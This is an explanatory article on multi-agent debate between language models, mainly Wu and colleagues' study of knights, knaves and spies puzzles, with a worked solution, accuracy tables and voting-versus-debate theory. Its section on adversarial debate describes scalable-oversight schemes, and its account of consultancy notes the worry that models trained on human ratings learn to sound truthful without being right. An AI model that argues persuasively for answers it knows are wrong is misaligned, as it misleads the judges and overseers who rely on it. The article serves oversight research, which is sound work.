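# Can Language Models Debate Logic Puzzles, and What Do Supporting Reasons Add?

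## The puzzles and the two kinds of debate

In artificial intelligence research, debate is a family of methods in which two or more language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) answer the same question and exchange arguments before anyone settles on an answer. Some researchers hope that a group of models will reach better answers than one model alone, while others hope that an argument between models will let a person check answers they could never have worked out themselves. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, gave small groups of models logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers and followed the discussions step by step to see whether the models were reasoning with one another or merely adding up their votes.

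### Knights, knaves and spies

The puzzles go back to the logician Raymond Smullyan, who described an island in a 1978 book where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A visitor hears a few islanders speak and has to work out which type each one is. Smullyan later added a third type, the normals, who sometimes tell the truth and sometimes lie. Wu and colleagues use this third type in their puzzles but call it a spy.

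Each character in a puzzle, called a player, has one of three roles. A knight always tells the truth, a knave always lies, and a spy may do either. Every player makes a statement about the players, and a game manager adds a hint that is always true. Each language model, called an agent, has to find every player's role.

When a puzzle has only knights and knaves, every statement limits which roles the players can have. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, treats each character as a true-or-false variable and each statement as a constraint, true if the speaker is a knight and false if the speaker is a knave. A solver program then does the checking. A spy's statement may be true or false, so on its own it rules nothing out, and an assignment that makes every player a spy is consistent with any set of statements. The hint has to rule out that assignment,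 for instance by fixing the number of spies.

Wu and colleagues chose the puzzles for three reasons. Solving one takes real deduction, because the solver must test each statement against the others. Each puzzle has a definite solution, so an experimenter can mark an answer right or wrong, both as a whole and for each player, which can't be done cleanly for a summary of a news article. And the agents can discuss the players one at a time, so the experimenter can see when an agent changed its mind and what it had just read. A computer can also generate unlimited new puzzles and set their difficulty through the number of characters, as *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) describes for the version without spies. An agent that solves a new puzzle is less likely to be reciting a solution from its training data.

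### A puzzle with four players

One of Wu and colleagues' puzzles has four players, Rachel, Violet, Olivia and Peter, and the hint is that exactly one of them is a spy. Their statements amount to this:

- Rachel: she and Violet have the same role.
- Violet: Rachel is telling the truth.
- Olivia: exactly one of Violet and Rachel is truthful.
- Peter: exactly one of two claims holds. Claim 1 is that the four players include an even number of knaves. Claim 2 is that an odd number of Rachel, Violet and Olivia are lying.

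Three possible roles for each of four players make 81 assignments, and the hint cuts these to 32. Most of the 32 fall quickly.

Violet's statement is true if Rachel's is true and false if Rachel's is false, so either both are telling the truth or both are lying. Olivia claims that exactly one of them is truthful, which is impossible. Olivia is therefore lying, so she is either a knave or the spy.

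Suppose Rachel and Violet are both lying. Then neither is a knight, and since Rachel's claim that they share a role is false, one is a knave and the other is the spy (it doesn't matter which). There is only one spy, so Olivia is a knave, and Peter is a knight or a knave.

Now suppose that Rachel and Violet are both telling the truth. Then they share a role. They cannot both be spies, so they are both knights. Olivia is a knave or the spy, as before. If she is the spy, Peter is a knight or a knave. If she is a knave, Peter must be the spy.

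Only Peter's statement is left for deciding among the cases. Claim 2 is true in all of them, since either one or all three of the other players are liars. Peter's statement is therefore true when claim 1 is false, that is, when the number of knaves is odd.

| Rachel and Violet | Olivia | Peter | Number of knaves | Peter's statement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One knave, one spy | Knave | Knight | 2 | False | Impossible: a knight would be lying |
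| One knave, one spy | Knave | Knave | 3 | True | Impossible: a knave would be truthful |
| Both knights | Spy | Knight | 0 | False | Impossible: a knight would be lying |
| Both knights | Spy | Knave | 1 | True | Impossible: a knave would be truthful |
| Both knights | Knave | Spy | 1 | True | Consistent |

Rachel and Violet are knights, Olivia is a knave and Peter is the spy. The spy tells the truth in this puzzle, so a solver who assumed that spies always lie would find no solution. In the sample puzzle that Wu and colleagues put into the agents' instructions, the spy lies.

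The example also suggests that these puzzles may not divide neatly into steps. No role is certain until the agent considers Peter's statement, and before then Rachel and Violet could still be liars. An agent that decides Rachel's role before considering Peter's statement is guessing, even if it guesses well, so the experimenters impose the player-by-player order of discussion on the puzzle.

The liars are characters in the puzzles, such as Olivia. Nobody tells the agents to lie, play a knave or mislead one another. They are instructed to deduce each player's role and give their argument for it. As far as the set-up goes, an agent that calls Olivia a knight has made a mistake rather than told a lie.

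### Multi-agent debate

The study belongs to a line of work on multi-agent debate, in which several models try to agree on an answer. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version. Several copies of a model answer a question independently. Each copy then receives the other copies' answers and reasoning, with a request to update its own. The exchange repeats for a few rounds.

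One example problem asks for the total number of gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The correct answer is 595. In the first round, one copy answers correctly and the other answers 225. In the second round, the copy that was wrong accepts that there are 140 rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560, which neither copy had proposed before. In the third round, it says it agrees with the other agent and answers 595.

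Du and colleagues found that this sort of exchange helps. On grade-school mathematics problems, a single model got 77% right, a majority vote among several models got 81%, and three models got 85% after two rounds of debate. Each figure has a margin of roughly four points, so it is unclear how much the exchange itself contributed. The evidence for debate was stronger on strings of arithmetic, where the vote got 69% right and debate got about 82%.

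Wu and colleagues' agents likewise discuss, may revise, and then vote. Some experimenters ask for a more combative tone, but this does not change the kind of debate. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), for example, one set of instructions, labeled "adversarial", has each model look for weaknesses in every position, including its own. A model may still agree once it is convinced, and none has to defend a wrong answer.

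### Adversarial debate before a judge

In adversarial debate, two models defend opposing answers, so at least one is defending a wrong answer. Each tries to persuade a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* while at OpenAI, to address a problem other than arithmetic accuracy.

People train AI systems partly by judging what the systems produce. This works when people can recognise a good result, even one they couldn't produce themselves. For example, most people can recognise a backflip but can't do one. It stops working when an answer has a flaw too subtle for the person to find. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the general problem, which researchers call scalable oversight, as how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system.

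Irving and colleagues proposed a game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer. The agents then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum (one agent's gain is the other's loss), so each agent has an incentive to expose errors in the other's case. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds, the best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly. Irving and colleagues supported the claim with an argument from complexity theory, but they treated whether it holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

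Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the judge leans towards Alice, until Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge did not know about the passport problem or the expedited service beforehand, and did not need to, because each agent had a motive to bring up what the other had left out.

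If Alice had instead answered the case for Bali by switching to Hawaii, she should have lost under the rules, because she had abandoned Alaska. By the same rule, the copy that changed its answer from 225 gems to 560 and then to 595 would have lost at the first change. Irving and colleagues grant that this rule is unnatural for human discussion, where people learn from each other. They are interested in the end of training, when both agents already use the best arguments they have.

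*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states the contrast formally. In adversarial debate, $a_i^t = a_i^0$ for every turn $t$, where $a_i^t$ is the answer that model $i$ holds at turn $t$, so a model ends with the answer it began with. In the collaborative protocol that the paper proposes, a model may keep its answer or adopt its opponent's at each turn, but a judge still gives the final verdict. The distinction between the two kinds of debate is therefore not perfectly sharp, since a judge can decide even when the models are free to revise their answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) blurs the distinction in another way. It also separates debate before a judge from discussion followed by a majority vote, but in its version one model proposes an answer and a critic may agree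 with it, so some "debates" contain no disagreement.

The judge is the person or model that decides whether an answer is right after reading the case for it. Experimenters put the judge at some disadvantage. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human judges answered questions about long science-fiction stories that only the debaters had read. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) mostly used weaker language models as stand-ins for people. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving asked what the debaters should be better at. When the judge has not read the story, the debaters' advantage is that they know more. A judge of a knights-and-knaves puzzle would have all the facts and could lack only the skill or patience to work through them.

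Measuring what an opponent adds requires a comparison without one. Michael and colleagues introduced such a comparison, called consultancy, in which a single expert, the consultant, argues for an answer and the judge can ask questions. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half of the time to represent a worry about training on human ratings. If raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the training rewards models for sounding truthful. Kenton and colleagues also tried open consultancy, in which the consultant picks the answer to argue for. The choice between the two affects any comparison, because almost any alternative looks good next to a consultant who must defend the wrong answer half of the time.

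Work on such arrangements continues. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) uses panels of three to seven judges, where earlier experiments used one.

### Answers with and without reasons

A bare assertion is an answer given without a reason, such as "Bali" or "Peter is the spy." A rationale is the reasons given with an answer, whether or not they are sound. For example, someone might argue that Peter's statement is true and that he is therefore a knight. This rationale leads to a wrong answer, because spies can tell the truth too. Someone else might argue that Olivia is lying and is therefore a knave. Her role is right, but the argument is bad because the liar could have been the spy. A judge who has not solved the puzzle sees two short, confident arguments and has to evaluate them.

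Wu and colleagues hold that agents in a good debate give reasons and do not merely assert conclusions. One question is whether their agents did so. When a group's answer improves after discussion, the agents may have found errors in one another's reasoning, or they may have pooled their answers much as a vote would. It can be hard to tell which happened. In the treasure chest example, the copy that finally answered 595 had already read the right answer twice, and its last message repeated the other agent's figures without saying where its own count of emeralds had gone wrong. The other question is whether a supporting reason helps an outside judge tell right answers from wrong ones, or makes both easier to accept.

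## The Knight–Knave–Spy experiment and its results

In a study published in November 2025, Wu and colleagues used 1,800 puzzles with four to nine players each. They measured difficulty by the number of players, since the number of possible assignments grows from 81 with four players to 19,683 with nine.

### How a group worked through a puzzle

Each group of agents followed the same procedure:

1. Each agent reads the puzzle alone and proposes a role for every player, with an explanation of under 100 words.
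2. The group debates one player. Each agent reads the other agents' positions and reasons, lists the agents it agrees and disagrees with, gives brief reasons, and chooses a role for that player.
3. Each agent then adjusts its own answer, giving a new complete solution for all the players.
4. The group repeats the debate and the adjustment for each of the other players.
5. Each agent reads the whole history and gives a final complete solution.
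6. The group votes on each player's role. If there is no majority, GPT-5, a stronger model than any of the agents, acts as supervisor and makes the decision.

The debate requires many responses per puzzle. With four players, each agent writes at least ten responses, six of which contain a complete solution. With eight players, each writes at least eighteen, ten of them with a complete solution. Each solution is a reaction to the other agents, but also another attempt at the puzzle.

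The agents are not allowed to answer "unknown", so an unsure agent has to choose the most likely role. Some of the answers are therefore guesses, and about a third of blind guesses about a role will be right.

While the group debates a player, each agent gets an odd instruction, "Do NOT consider other players' roles when making your decision", even though the roles depend on one another. In the four-player puzzle above, an agent can't tell whether Olivia is a knave or the spy without considering Peter's role, so an agent that obeyed the instruction could not finish the deduction. The same prompt also includes the majority's decisions about the players already debated, which the agent is supposed to ignore.

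Wu and colleagues presumably wanted to keep each exchange on one player. The instruction may do little harm to the answers, because an agent can repeat the role from its last complete solution, which it reached by considering every player. It may do more harm to the reasons, because an agent that avoids mentioning Peter can't give a full argument about Olivia, although the other agents also see the explanation it gave with its earlier solution.

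The answer format also matters, because the initial proposal requires the agent to list the roles before writing the explanation. A language model produces text in order, so one that does no separate reasoning beforehand commits to the roles before writing any of the argument. The instructions include a worked example and tell the agent to work through the possibilities, but the format could still have lowered some agents' initial scores. In the later stages, each agent is given several written explanations, including its own, before it answers. Part of the improvement could come from having that text to work from.

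The supervisor is told to decide based on the best arguments in the debate, but its instructions also contain the puzzle. When GPT-5 breaks a tie correctly, it may therefore have followed a good argument or solved the puzzle on its own.

### The teams and the six factors

The agents were small models by 2025 standards, including GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 mini from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from Google. Wu and colleagues also tested models from ByteDance and from Alibaba's Qwen family. Their total budget for running models was about $500.

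They built homogeneous teams, with all strong or all weak agents, and several mixed teams. One mix was meant to be balanced, one was a "stress" mix with more weak or overconfident agents, and one was made up of strong agents. Starting from a default arrangement, they then varied six factors:

- the number of agents in the team
- the composition of the team
- whether the agents could see how confident the others said they were
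- the order of the debate
- the depth of the debate, or how long the exchange ran
- the number of players in the puzzle

Team composition made a clear difference. The strong homogeneous team beat the weak one at every puzzle size, and the strong mixed team did best. The stress mix lagged behind. When all the agents were weak, changing the debate's order or depth, or whether confidence was visible, had a negligible effect.

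In their abstract, Wu and colleagues name reasoning strength and group diversity as the dominant drivers of success. Their results support the claim about strength better than the claim about diversity. They describe the strong mixed team's advantage over the strong homogeneous team as modest but consistent, and add that diversity could not make up for a team of weak agents.

### Strict and smooth accuracy

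There are two ways to mark a solution. Strict accuracy counts a puzzle as solved only if every role is right:

$$\text{Strict accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

Here $N$ is the number of puzzles, $y_i$ is the correct assignment of roles in puzzle $i$, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the assignment that the group or agent gave. The term $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if the two match completely and 0 if they don't.

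Smooth accuracy gives partial credit. It takes the share of players whose role is right in each puzzle and averages it over the puzzles:

$$\text{Smooth accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{P_i}$$

$P_i$ is the number of players in puzzle $i$, and $c_i$ is the number whose roles the agent identifies correctly. If an agent gets Rachel, Violet and Olivia right but wrongly calls Peter a knight, it scores 0.75 on the smooth measure and 0 on the strict one. An agent that guesses every role at random averages about 0.33 on the smooth measure for a puzzle of any size. On the strict measure, it solves an average of one four-player puzzle in 81.

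Wu and colleagues also average each measure over the rounds of a debate, to reward groups that find the answer early. On the strict version, a group scores 1 if it has the correct solution from the first of four rounds and 0.25 if it finds it only in the fourth.

### Accuracy before and after debate

Accuracy rose a great deal at each of the three puzzle sizes for which Wu and colleagues compare answers before and after debate.

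| Players | Group vote, before | Group vote, after | Single agents, before | Single agents, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.33% | 69.33% | 35.33% | 77.11% |
| 6 | 6.00% | 46.67% | 27.11% | 55.56% |
| 8 | 3.33% | 36.00% | 22.66% | 44.89% |

These gains are too large to be noise. The group percentages all match whole numbers of puzzles out of 150, and the single-agent percentages match whole numbers out of 450, so the experiment probably used 150 puzzles of each size, with three agents working on each puzzle. If so, the groups went from solving 26 of the four-player puzzles to 104, and from 5 of the eight-player puzzles to 54.

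The group vote in the table is less accurate than the average agent, although people usually take votes among models because they expect the opposite. The figures for single agents must also count whole solutions, since random guessing would get a third of the individual roles right and the lowest figure is only 22.66%. A vote can do worse than the average voter when the correct answers are in the minority. If one agent solves a puzzle and two others make the same mistake, a third of the agents are right and the group is wrong. This seems a likely explanation in teams that mix strong and weak agents.

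The gap narrows after debate, but at every size the average agent still does better than the vote. So on some puzzles, the group gave a different answer even though at least one agent finished with a fully correct solution.

The size of the gain therefore depends on the baseline. On four-player puzzles, the final vote is 52 points above the initial vote but only 34 points above the average agent working alone. The gain over the average agent is about 20 points for six players and about 13 for eight. These are still substantial improvements, but someone deciding whether to run a group or ask one agent would want these smaller figures, along with how the team's best agent did alone.

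Wu and colleagues say that debate helped more on the easier puzzles, which is true in percentage points. The group vote's accuracy rose by 52 points on four-player puzzles and by about 33 on eight-player puzzles. The proportional gain was larger on the eight-player puzzles, where accuracy rose almost elevenfold, compared with fourfold on the four-player ones.

Strict accuracy also falls as puzzles grow even if no individual role becomes harder to find, because there are more roles to get right. If a group had the same chance of being right about each player, independently of the others, the strict scores would imply that the initial vote was right about roughly 65% of roles in four-player puzzles, 63% in six-player puzzles and 65% in eight-player puzzles. After debate, the figures would be 91%, 88% and 88%. These are not estimates of the groups' smooth accuracy, because in a real puzzle one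 mistake tends to lead to others. But they show that strict accuracy could fall from 69% to 36% with only a small change in how often the groups got each player right.

### What predicted a correct final answer

To separate the factors, Wu and colleagues ran a linear regression, which estimates how much the final smooth accuracy changes with each factor when the other factors in the model stay the same. It had 745 observations. The main results were:

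| Factor | Coefficient | Standard error | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial smooth accuracy | 0.600 | 0.100 | Yes |
| No clear majority at the start | 0.085 | 0.020 | Yes |
| Number of agents | 0.066 | 0.014 | Yes |
| Number of players | −0.030 | 0.007 | Yes |
| Same debate order | 0.035 | 0.019 | No |
| Visible confidence | 0.023 | 0.017 | No |
| Debate depth | 0.019 | 0.015 | No |

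The coefficients have different units, so the ninefold difference between those for initial accuracy and an extra agent doesn't measure their relative importance. The 0.600 is the predicted difference in final accuracy between a team that starts with every role wrong and one that starts with every role right. A more realistic difference of 10 points in initial accuracy goes with a difference of 6 points in final accuracy. One extra agent goes with a gain of 6.6 points, and one extra player in the puzzle with a loss of 3 points, so larger puzzles seem somewhat harder role by role, apart from the effect of strict marking.

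The model explains about 39% of the variation in final accuracy ($R^2 = 0.393$). It also includes separate terms for the initial accuracy of the strong and weak agents, which overlap with the accuracy of the team as a whole, so it is hard to say how much each of these predictors contributes.

The most interesting result is that agents did better on puzzles where they initially disagreed. Wu and colleagues call a puzzle "chaotic" when the agents' first answers contain no clear majority, and final smooth accuracy was 8.5 points higher on these puzzles than on otherwise similar ones. A plausible reason is that an agent with the right answer has no wrong majority to overcome. The regression can't confirm this because the experimenters didn't create the disagreement, and puzzles that divide a team may differ from the rest in other ways.

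The result for team size is harder to interpret because Wu and colleagues made the larger team by adding the strongest agent, which also made the team stronger. The regression controls for the agents' initial accuracy, but a strong agent may also be better at spotting mistakes during the debate, and the coefficient for team size would include that effect. To isolate the effect of size, they would have had to add another agent of average strength or a copy of one already in the team.

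Wu and colleagues also give two different accounts of this result. In their analysis, they call initial accuracy and team size the strongest predictors of success. In their discussion, they list team size, debate depth and visible confidence among the structural factors that had only limited influence. The regression numerically supports the first account, but given the confounding, it would be unwise to conclude that bigger teams debate better.

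The effects of order, confidence and depth were not significant, but the data are compatible with effects large enough to be useful as well as with no effect. The 95% confidence interval for keeping the debate order the same runs from about −0.2 to 7 points, and its upper end is above the estimate for adding an agent. The interval for visible confidence runs from about −1 to 6 points. Confidence may also merit further study because a later paper, *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), examined the role of confidence and diversity and reported that simple changes to the method can make debate substantially more effective.

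Wu and colleagues ran a second regression to predict how much the agents agreed during the debate. Agents tended to agree more on larger puzzles, though they were less accurate on them in the first regression. Groups that initially disagreed tended to agree less during the debate but to be more accurate. A group's agreement is therefore a poor guide to whether its answer is right.

Larger teams also agreed more, but this may be partly due to how agreement was measured. Agents count as agreeing about a player if at least half of them choose the same role, which takes two agents in a team of either three or four. Because there are only three roles, at least two of four agents must always match, so a team of four would get a perfect agreement score even if its agents answered at random.

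### Newer models and harder puzzles

The agents had plenty of room to improve, because alone they solved only about a third of the smallest puzzles. Newer models may have much less. In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) listed in *When does debate help a weak judge?* the datasets they had tried and abandoned while looking for tests of debate. Their models had saturated two of them, Knights and Knaves (the puzzle without spies) and a set of logic puzzles called ZebraLogic, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between models. The remaining errors were no more than one would expect from mistakes in the answer key.

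Their models included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both much stronger than the agents in the 2025 experiment. The post does not give scores for the abandoned puzzles, however, or identify which models reached the ceiling. For logic, Elasky and colleagues instead used ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids. Working alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the problems and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5%.

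ZebraLogic tests models on zebra puzzles, in which the solver reads clues about a row of houses and works out, for example, who lives in each one and which pet they keep. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) cites an official leaderboard where the best score in June 2026 was 91.7%. That score came from OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from January 2025, so the leaderboard probably understates what the best models could do by June 2026.

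Skaisgiris and colleagues also tested small models that anyone can download. One of them, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), solved 70.9% of the puzzles without help. The average hides a steep decline with size:

| Possible assignments in the zebra puzzle | Solved by the Qwen3 model alone |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | 99.38% |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 95.71% |
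| 1 million to 10 billion | 55% |
| 10 billion or more | 6.5% |

Wu and colleagues' puzzles are small by this count. A six-player puzzle has 729 possible assignments and an eight-player puzzle has 6,561, which would put them in the first two rows. The comparison is crude, because a solver can take every clue in a zebra puzzle as true but has to work out which statements to believe in a puzzle about liars. Still, it suggests that a good small model from 2025 could handle searches of this size, and that the agents' low initial scores may be partly due to the difficulty of reasoning about liars, or to having to answer before explaining.

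Skaisgiris and colleagues limited each answer to about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which affects the scores for the larger zebra puzzles. Under this limit, a version of the same Qwen3 model trained to reason at length solved only 35.5% of the puzzles, about half as many as the ordinary version. Skaisgiris and colleagues suggest that the longer reasoning may have confused the model. It may also have reached the limit before it could answer.

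Much of the difficulty lay in searching for a solution rather than understanding the clues. Skaisgiris and colleagues had a 24-billion-parameter model only translate the clues into a formal description, then used a conventional solver to find the solution. This combination solved 97.9% of the puzzles. Someone who only wanted answers to such puzzles would do better with a solver than with a debate.

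However, the puzzles remain useful for training models. *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, from September 2026, uses Knights and Knaves puzzles with two to eight characters. Larger puzzles are also still difficult for small models. Skaisgiris and colleagues generated 400 larger zebra puzzles, with up to eight houses and ten properties per house. None of the small models they tested solved more than 1.25% of these puzzles alone, even with a limit of about 30,000 tokens.

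None of these scores comes from puzzles with spies, so they don't show how a current model would do on the 2025 set. Wu and colleagues warn that stronger models might behave differently in a debate. If a current model solved almost every puzzle with four to nine players on its own, discussion could add almost nothing, and repeating the experiment would require larger puzzles. The rise from 17% to 69% was measured in groups of small 2025 models on problems that most of them could not solve alone.

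## Did the models debate or only pool their answers?

A group of agents can do better after a discussion even if none of them learned from an argument. The improvement has at least four possible explanations, which imply different results.

| Explanation | How the group improves | What an experimenter would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Scattered errors cancel out when the group counts its answers | A vote on the first answers does as well as a vote after discussion, and the average agent doesn't improve |
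| Spreading | Other agents take over the answer of one that was right from the start | The average agent improves, but only on questions that somebody got right at first |
| Extra attempts | Each agent answers again and does better | Agents improve just as much when they answer again without reading one another |
| Argument | An agent reads a reason and finds its own mistake | Agents improve more when they see reasons than when they see bare answers, and sometimes solve a question that all of them had got wrong |

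The explanations can overlap, since an agent that comes round to a right answer may have copied it or followed the reasoning behind it.

Voting can't explain the improvement in the puzzle experiment, because the groups' scores before debate already came from a vote and the average agent improved too. But in other experiments, voting accounts for most of the benefit of using several agents. The theory behind that finding helps explain what a discussion has to do to improve on voting.

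### Voting without discussion

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) ran five copies of a small model on questions from seven tests, including arithmetic, medicine and formal logic. It compared a majority vote on their first answers with several kinds of debate, each lasting two, three or five rounds.

| Average accuracy on the seven tests | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
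| Best debate arrangement | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Both groups would have scored higher by voting immediately than by debating. For Qwen, though, the difference comes from the two mathematics tests, especially arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other five tests, Qwen's debates averaged 70.3% and its vote 69.1%. Llama's vote still scored higher than its debates on those five.

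Choi and colleagues also found that the comparison can depend on how a program extracts the answers. On grade-school mathematics, the vote scored 94% and debate 89% when every agent had to put its final answer in a fixed format. When they used the extraction method from Du and colleagues' 2023 study instead, the vote fell to 67% and debate to 75%. Some of debate's advantage in earlier experiments may therefore have come from the program misreading correct answers.

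How useful debate appears also depends on what it is compared with. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five debate methods with four models on nine tests, mostly allowing six model calls per question. It compared each method with a single agent told to think step by step. Each debate method did significantly better than this agent in at most 20% of the 36 combinations of model and test. Asking the single agent several times and taking a vote usually did better still.

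Zhang and colleagues reproduced the earlier successes of debate when they compared it with an agent that was not told to think step by step. Debate did better in 34 of 45 such comparisons using GPT-4o mini. On a general-knowledge test, the instruction alone raised that model's score from 65% to 81%. Du and colleagues' debate method scored 75%, which was better than the model without the instruction but worse than the model with it.

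Debate did relatively well in mathematics. On a set of competition problems, Du and colleagues' method scored 75.4%, compared with 74.0% for repeated sampling and a vote. That difference is small given the variation between runs. All five debate methods improved when the agents drew on different models instead of one, which is relevant to the puzzle study's mixed teams.

### Why counting answers leaves the average unchanged

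Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of how an agent changes its mind. Each agent keeps a count for each possible answer. An agent with a count of three for the right answer and two for a wrong one has a belief of 3/5 in the right answer and gives that answer 60% of the time. When it reads the group's answers, including its own, it adds one to an answer's count each time that answer appears.

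In symbols, agent $i$'s belief in the right answer after round $t$ is

$$p_{i,t} = \frac{\alpha_{i,t-1} + c_{i,t}}{A_{i,t-1} + n_i}$$

Here $\alpha_{i,t-1}$ is the agent's earlier count for the right answer, $A_{i,t-1}$ is its earlier total for all answers, $n_i$ is the number of answers it reads, and $c_{i,t}$ is how many of those are right.

Suppose five such agents each start with three counts out of five for the right answer, a belief of 0.6. On average, three of them will answer correctly, so each agent will then have six counts out of ten, which is still 0.6. The belief rises to 0.8 if all five answer correctly and falls to 0.3 if all five are wrong, but over many debates the gains and losses cancel.

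A quantity that behaves like this is called a martingale. Its expected next value, given everything so far, is its present value:

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{i,t} \mid \text{history}] = p_{i,t-1}$$

The result holds if the average belief among the agents that agent $i$ reads equals agent $i$'s own belief. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition.

A vote can still help such a group. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 68% of the time, and more agents would raise that figure. Discussion makes the mistakes less independent, because all the agents have read the same answers, so a vote taken afterwards corrects fewer of them.

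But the agents in this model only count answers. They never consider a reason or look at the question again, so the theorem can't show that arguments fail to correct mistakes. It takes experiments to find out whether real language models behave this way.

The experimental support is mixed. Choi and colleagues describe the average agent's accuracy as essentially flat over five rounds. Qwen's accuracy stayed at 80% on the medical questions but fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic, the test most like the puzzles. Their series also starts at round 1, so it leaves out the answers given before any discussion, which they call round 0. Qwen's arithmetic accuracy was 81% in separate single-agent runs and 54% at round 1, so the largest change may have come before the series starts.

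A more direct test supports the model better. Choi and colleagues stopped debates about formal logic at three points, ran the next round five times from each point, and compared the average accuracy before and after. The average never changed by more than 2.3 percentage points.

They also tried a version in which an agent that reached the right answer had to keep it. Qwen scored 68% on formal logic after five rounds, compared with 50% in an ordinary debate. Nobody could use this method in practice, since it requires knowing the answers. The higher score suggests that agents often reach a right answer and then give it up, but it doesn't show whether they reached it through discussion or by trying again.

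### Unequal agents, and agents that check

The default team in the puzzle experiment combined three different models, which Wu and colleagues classed as strong (GPT-5 nano), medium (Qwen-Turbo) and weak (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). Such a team does not meet the condition for the martingale, because the strong agent's belief in the right answer is above the average and the weak agent's is below it.

Choi and colleagues show that the group's overall belief can remain a martingale even then, if all the agents read one another and are equally easy to move. Suppose three agents have beliefs of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 in the right answer, each based on three counts. After one round, the expected beliefs are about 0.62, 0.37 and 0.32. The strong agent's belief falls and the weaker agents' beliefs rise, but the average stays at 0.43.

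If the strong agent starts with twelve counts instead of three, its expected belief falls only to 0.73, the others improve as before, and the average rises to 0.47. So the right answer can spread through an unequal team even if the agents only count, as long as the better agent is also harder to sway; a weak agent that was hard to sway would pull the group away from the right answer.

Several papers from 2026 change the model so that discussion can help. Zhu and colleagues keep the counting but choose a more varied set of first answers, so that at least one is more likely to be right. They also train agents to report how confident they are and to give confident answers more weight. If more confident answers are more often right, the group's belief drifts towards the truth. In their experiments, these changes beat both ordinary debate and a majority vote on six tests.

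*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a step in which an agent assesses what it has read before revising its belief. If these assessments favour the right answer on average, the agent's belief in that answer is no longer a martingale and tends to rise. This step brings argument into the mathematics, but the conclusion that debate helps agents that can tell good arguments from bad ones is close to being an assumption. The paper proposes training agents to make that distinction.

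*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the martingale theory with a rival theory, in which one response that strongly fits the truth is enough to raise the group's expected accuracy in the next round. The martingale theory assumes that the agents have matching beliefs, while the rival theory assumes that at least one agent has already found a good answer.

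*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) proposes giving each agent different evidence. It cites an argument from information theory that a closed group can only lose information about the truth as it talks. This is a serious concern for forecasting, but it has little force for a logic puzzle, where the statements and the hint already determine the answer. The agents reread both at every stage and only need to deduce the answer correctly.

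### How often an agent was right at the start

A correct answer can spread through a group only if at least one agent has it. Wu and colleagues do not report how often at least one agent had the full solution before the debate, but their accuracy figures imply a minimum. The derivation below is original to this reference and assumes that each group had three agents and that the accuracies of the agents and of the vote are both strict. It also assumes that the vote is right whenever two agents have every role right, which follows from voting on one player at a time.

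If there were 150 four-player puzzles, as is probable, the agents gave 159 fully correct solutions before debate, and the vote was right on 26 puzzles. On each of the other 124, at most one agent was fully right, since two would have won the vote. Even if all three agents solved all 26, those puzzles account for only 78 of the 159 correct solutions. The remaining 81 must come from 81 different puzzles, so at least one agent had the full solution on at least 107 puzzles, or 71%.

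For the general case, let $a_k$ be the share of puzzles on which exactly $k$ agents are fully right, $m$ the average agent's accuracy, and $v$ the vote's accuracy. Then $3m = a_1 + 2a_2 + 3a_3$ and $v \geq a_2 + a_3$, so the share of puzzles that some agent solved is

$$a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = 3m - a_2 - 2a_3 \geq 3m - 2v$$

The same calculation works for the answers after debate.

| Players | Some agent right before debate | Group vote right after debate | Some agent right after debate |
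|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | At least 71% | 69% | At least 93% |
| 6 | At least 69% | 47% | At least 73% |
| 8 | At least 61% | 36% | At least 63% |

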